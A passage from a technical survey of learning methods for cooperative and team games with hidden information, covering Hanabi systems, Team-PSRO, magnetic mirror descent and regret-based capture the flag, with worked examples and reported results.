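The second test was a simplified form of bridge bidding without opponents. Each partner has one of 12 hands, and a bid both describes the hand and uses up some of the remaining bids. The game has more than 50,000 states. CAPI solved it in 18 of 32 runs, and the baselines again never did. Training the factorised table by gradient ascent guarantees only a local optimum, which the search often but not always escapes. The global optimum is known in both games, so the success rates measure how often CAPI finds it.

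CAPI cannot play Hanabi because it has to list every private state. Sokota and colleagues' stated goal for future work was a method that plays small games as well as CAPI and large ones as well as BAD.

### Hanabi since then

Search has improved the results in the full game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a system that searches during play. When both players search, it averages 24.65 points over 10,000 two-player games, 0.35 short of the maximum, and gets a perfect score in 78 per cent of them. BAD was 0.83 points short. With three, four and five players, Ataraxos averages 24.86, 24.85 and 24.41 points.

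Sokota and colleagues describe SPARTA, an earlier search method for Hanabi, which starts from a given policy and tests each possible next action by simulating the rest of the game. With enough simulations, the result is never worse than the starting policy. This guarantee holds even if the network is imperfect, but it doesn't show how far the team is from the optimum.

These scores are for partners who trained together. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained ten agents separately with a standard policy-gradient method on a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. When agents from different runs were paired, their scores dropped drastically. Scores dropped less for agents trained with the paper's own method, in which one randomly chosen player acts as an adversary during training. A team in this report's setting agrees on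 everything in advance, so it can take all its members from one run. But the experiment shows how arbitrary learned conventions are, which matters for methods that recombine players.

Language models approach Hanabi differently, because they start with general knowledge but no agreed conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (January 2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters, which scored about 3 points lower than the frontier models of the time, in a game with a maximum score of 25. The paper still described human-level play as a goal, though newer models may have changed this. It suggests letting a model see its own hand while it scores possible moves for the training data. These scores could mislead in the same way as a critic that receives only the true state, since a hint looks worthless to a scorer that already knows the cards.

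### What changes with an opponent

BAD and CAPI assume that the team has no opponent. One fixed joint plan is then always good enough, so it doesn't matter that a factorised table cannot represent every mix of prescriptions. In a game with an opponent, this limitation can be serious.

In the hidden-message game, T1 has to announce the true bit in half of the games and its opposite in the other half, according to a secret draw. A factorised table draws the announcement for bit 0 and the announcement for bit 1 separately. If both draws are 50/50, half of the resulting prescriptions have T1 make the same announcement for either bit, so T2 learns nothing from it, and the team averages −0.25. No factorised table guarantees more than about −0.24, whereas using one coin to set both announcements guarantees 0. A shared seed doesn't fix this, because it only lets T2 know which prescription came up.

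Giving the network a shared random value, like STAC's signal, would fix this, because it could then choose the true announcement on one value and the opposite on another. Neither Foerster and colleagues nor Sokota and colleagues tested a game with an opponent, so how well the combination learns is an open question.

### A population of whole teams

In 2023, McAleer, Farina and colleagues took another route in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*. Their method works on the original game, with no coordinator and no refinement. It extends policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method for two-player games that builds up a population of policies, to two opposing teams:

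1. Each side starts with a population of at least one team, meaning one policy network per member.
2. Every team on one side plays sampled games against every team on the other, which fills in a table of average payoffs.
3. The algorithm solves this table as a small two-player game and obtains a probability for every team in each population.
4. Each side trains a new team against the other side's mix and adds it to its population.
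5. The process repeats until the new teams gain almost nothing.

Before a real game, the members secretly draw one team from the population according to its probability, and each uses their own network from that team. The draw serves as the signal. Its values can have different probabilities, whereas STAC requires them to be equally likely. Each round of training adds another value. In the unbalanced coordination game, two teams are enough to reach the TMECor, just as two plans were enough for column generation.

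The table grows by only one team per side in each round, so games that need many plans take many rounds. The balanced coordination game repeated ten times needs at least 1,024 signals, so Team-PSRO would need about a thousand rounds of training to reach the exact value. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, it has to add every joint plan before it stops.

They also tried combining members from different teams to get more out of each round. Ten teams of two give 100 possible pairs, but if both sides combine members this way, the table grows from 100 match-ups to 10,000. Whether the extra pairs are useful depends on the game. In the coordination game, pairing a member who goes left with one who goes right makes a team that never wins. In card games with learned conventions, the Hanabi experiments suggest that partners from different training runs will often misread each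 other.

### Why the best response is the hard part

McAleer and colleagues prove that the method ends in a TMECor if every best response is exact. Each round either adds a new joint plan or stops, and there are finitely many plans, so the method must eventually stop. When it does, neither side has a plan in the whole game that beats its current mix, which is the definition of a TMECor.

A weaker version holds for learned responses. Suppose each new team is within ε of the best possible response, and the measured gains of the two new teams add up to η. The true exploitability, the sum of what both sides could gain, is then at most η + 2ε. Training measures η but not ε. McAleer and colleagues call η the approximate exploitability and note that it is only a lower bound on the exact figure.

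The size of ε depends on how well the team can respond to a fixed mix of opposing strategies. Against such a mix, the opponents' moves can be treated as chance events, so the team faces a purely cooperative game in which its members hold private cards. Finding the best joint plan in such a game is NP-hard. Team-PSRO searches for one with MAPPO, a version of the policy-gradient method PPO for teams, whose critic sees the partner's cards during training. MAPPO's actors must still discover conventions by trial and error.

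The card-naming game shows how the measure can fail. When the king is worth 10, the learners may settle on a plan in which T1 always says "yes" and T2 always names the king. This earns 3.33 instead of the best possible 3.67, but neither player gains by changing alone. If T1 starts to signal, T2 ignores it, and if T2 starts to listen, T1's constant "yes" tells it nothing about the card. A response learner stuck there would find no gain, so η would be zero although the team could earn 0.33 more. The population cannot help, because this game has no opponent and the first best response is the entire problem.

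If a team faces one opponent instead of another team, finding the opponent's best response is an ordinary single-player learning problem. Private information inside the team then affects only the team's own best response, so the opponent's measured gain would be more reliable than the team's.

### Tests on poker, dice and football

For small games, McAleer and colleagues computed exact best responses with an integer program adapted from Celli and Gatti, rather than with neural networks, and measured exploitability exactly. One game was Kuhn poker with 13 ranks, played between two teams of two. It has 17,160 deals with 33 endings each, or 566,280 leaves. The other was a small form of liar's dice with 4,080 leaves.

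For the same number of best responses, the population method reached lower exploitability than Fictitious Team Play in both games. Recombining team members reduced the number of rounds further but took much longer in real time, because best responses were quick to compute and the larger table was slow to fill in. In Kuhn poker, exploitability also stopped falling before it reached zero, even with exact best responses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets no useful limit on the number of rounds, but it weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that the method converges to a TMECor in these games.

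The learned version played Google Research Football, a simulated football game, with five players per side. A built-in program controlled the goalkeepers. Each of the four learned players saw its own team, the ball and the three nearest opponents, so two opponents were always hidden. Each method trained for 1.5 billion steps on 256 processors and eight graphics cards, with three random seeds.

Team-PSRO beat ordinary self-play when both used the same MAPPO learner, and the version that recombined teams did best. The ranking was the same for Elo ratings, goal difference against the built-in program, and a comparison of whole populations. It was also the same when every player could see everything. Recombining was worthwhile here because training a new team took far more computation than testing one.

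The football experiments cannot show whether the method handles private cards, because teammates see much of the same field and the advantage over self-play didn't depend on hiding anything. Nobody can compute a best response in a game of that size, so the results measure how the teams did against particular opponents, not how exploitable they are. Exact measurements exist only for a version without learning. Training MAPPO responses on a small poker game and then computing exact exploitability would provide them for the learned version.

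### Self-play with smaller steps

Such measurements exist for PSRO, the two-player method that Team-PSRO extends, and they aren't encouraging. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* introduces fast programs that compute exact exploitability in five two-player games with 6 to 27 million information sets each. One is a form of liar's dice, and the other four are hidden-move versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. The paper reports 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each, using seven algorithms. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium with some random seeds but not with others. Policy-gradient methods did best overall.

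These methods work by self-play, which can go in circles, as it did in the coordination game without STAC's signal. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the policy-gradient methods in the study, limits such cycling. At each information set, the new policy π_{t+1} is the π that maximises

E_π[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed distribution ρ, usually uniform, so it acts like STAC's entropy bonus. The third term keeps the policy close to the previous one, π_t, and η sets the step size.

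Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while the learner plays all three equally. The learner's expected payoff is 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, the update moves the learner to 33 per cent rock, 41 per cent paper and 26 per cent scissors. Switching to the best reply would mean always playing paper, which the opponent could then beat every time with scissors.

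The study's hypothesis is that well-tuned methods of this type match or beat those based on fictitious play, PSRO and counterfactual regret. The type includes PPO, which also rewards randomness and limits the size of updates, and which is the basis of MAPPO. The researchers stress that they haven't proved the hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble each other, they tested only the original PSRO, not its many successors, and longer training might change the ranking. They also did the tuning themselves, expecting the policy-gradient methods to win, although they published every run.

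There is some theoretical support for these methods. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training comes close to that equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than the last policy coming close. The regularised game also differs slightly from the real one, because it gives players a small bonus for departing somewhat from the best strategy.

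Both the hypothesis and the theorem concern two individual players with opposite interests, and none of the five test games has teams, so the result can't be assumed to apply to teams. In the balanced coordination game, a better update rule for separate networks could stop the cycling, but the team would still get at most half the payoff it could get with a shared signal. If the networks received a signal, the pull towards mixing evenly between actions would hurt the team, as STAC's entropy bonus may have done.

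A policy-gradient method could play the belief game of Carminati and colleagues directly, since that game has two players with perfect recall and so falls within the two-player hypothesis. The method would need a table like BAD's to produce the prescriptions and a signal to mix them. The resulting policy's exploitability would be the team's true exploitability in the original game, and in small games the exact solvers could supply the value to compare it with. The study's conclusion mentions earlier successes of PPO in cooperative games as a sign that one simple method might work for all kinds of games. A card game between teams would test this, because it requires both secrecy from the opponent and communication with the partner.

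### When the opponent holds the secret

Some team games have private information but avoid the problems of poker. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies capture the flag on a network of points. In its main experiment, three Blue players search for a flag that two Red players defend. The flag is in one of three places, and only Red knows which. Blue can see the flag only from certain nearby points and has 16 moves to capture it.

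Each Blue player's policy depends on the observation history of the whole Blue team, so no Blue player has information that another lacks. If that history includes their own moves, the merged Blue player has perfect recall and needs neither a refinement nor prescriptions. If one Blue scout could see the flag but had no way to report it, the team would face the same problem as in the card-naming game.

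Blue doesn't know how likely each location is. A standard equilibrium assumes known odds, such as 10 per cent for the left flag, 35 for the right and 55 for the middle, but Red might choose the location to exploit that assumption. Aggarwal and How therefore let the odds change in any way that keeps unlikely locations unlikely. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the left flag's probability can never exceed that threshold, but the right and middle flags can have any probability. Blue's regret for each location is how much more it could earn against the same Red strategy if it knew the location. Blue minimises its worst average regret over all the permitted odds.

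In a small example with five possible actions and three hidden types, the method's payoff averaged 0.735 over the permitted odds, compared with 0.696 for a method that maximises the worst payoff over the same odds. The first method's worst payoff was lower, at 0.435 compared with 0.627, so a team that has to limit its worst result would choose the other method.

For capture the flag, the researchers trained Blue teams with MAPPO inside a population method like Team-PSRO. They compared four training objectives against three fixed Red strategies, with 24 random seeds per combination, for a total of 288 training runs. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the new method had lower worst-case regret.

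| New method compared with | Red plays the standard equilibrium | Red plays the minimax-regret strategy | Red plays the new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the assumed odds | −0.183 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
| Minimising regret over all possible odds | −0.628 | −0.039 (unclear) | −0.059 |
| Maximising the worst payoff over the permitted odds | +0.013 (unclear) | +0.033 (unclear) | +0.005 (unclear) |

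"Unclear" marks differences whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The new method clearly improved on trusting the assumed odds, but average payoffs were about the same. It had no consistent advantage over maximising the worst payoff, so the benefit may come mostly from allowing for changed odds rather than from using regret.

The exact version of the algorithm reaches its equilibrium in finitely many steps if it compares Blue with the best strategy in the whole game. The learned version compares Blue only with strategies in its population and uses approximate responses, and Aggarwal and How state that the guarantee doesn't extend to it. The experiment covers only Blue's half of one round, with Red's strategies fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how much an adapting Red team could exploit Blue. The reported regret is computed from the best policies found with any of the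 four objectives for the same seed, so the true regret is higher if all of them missed a better way to search.
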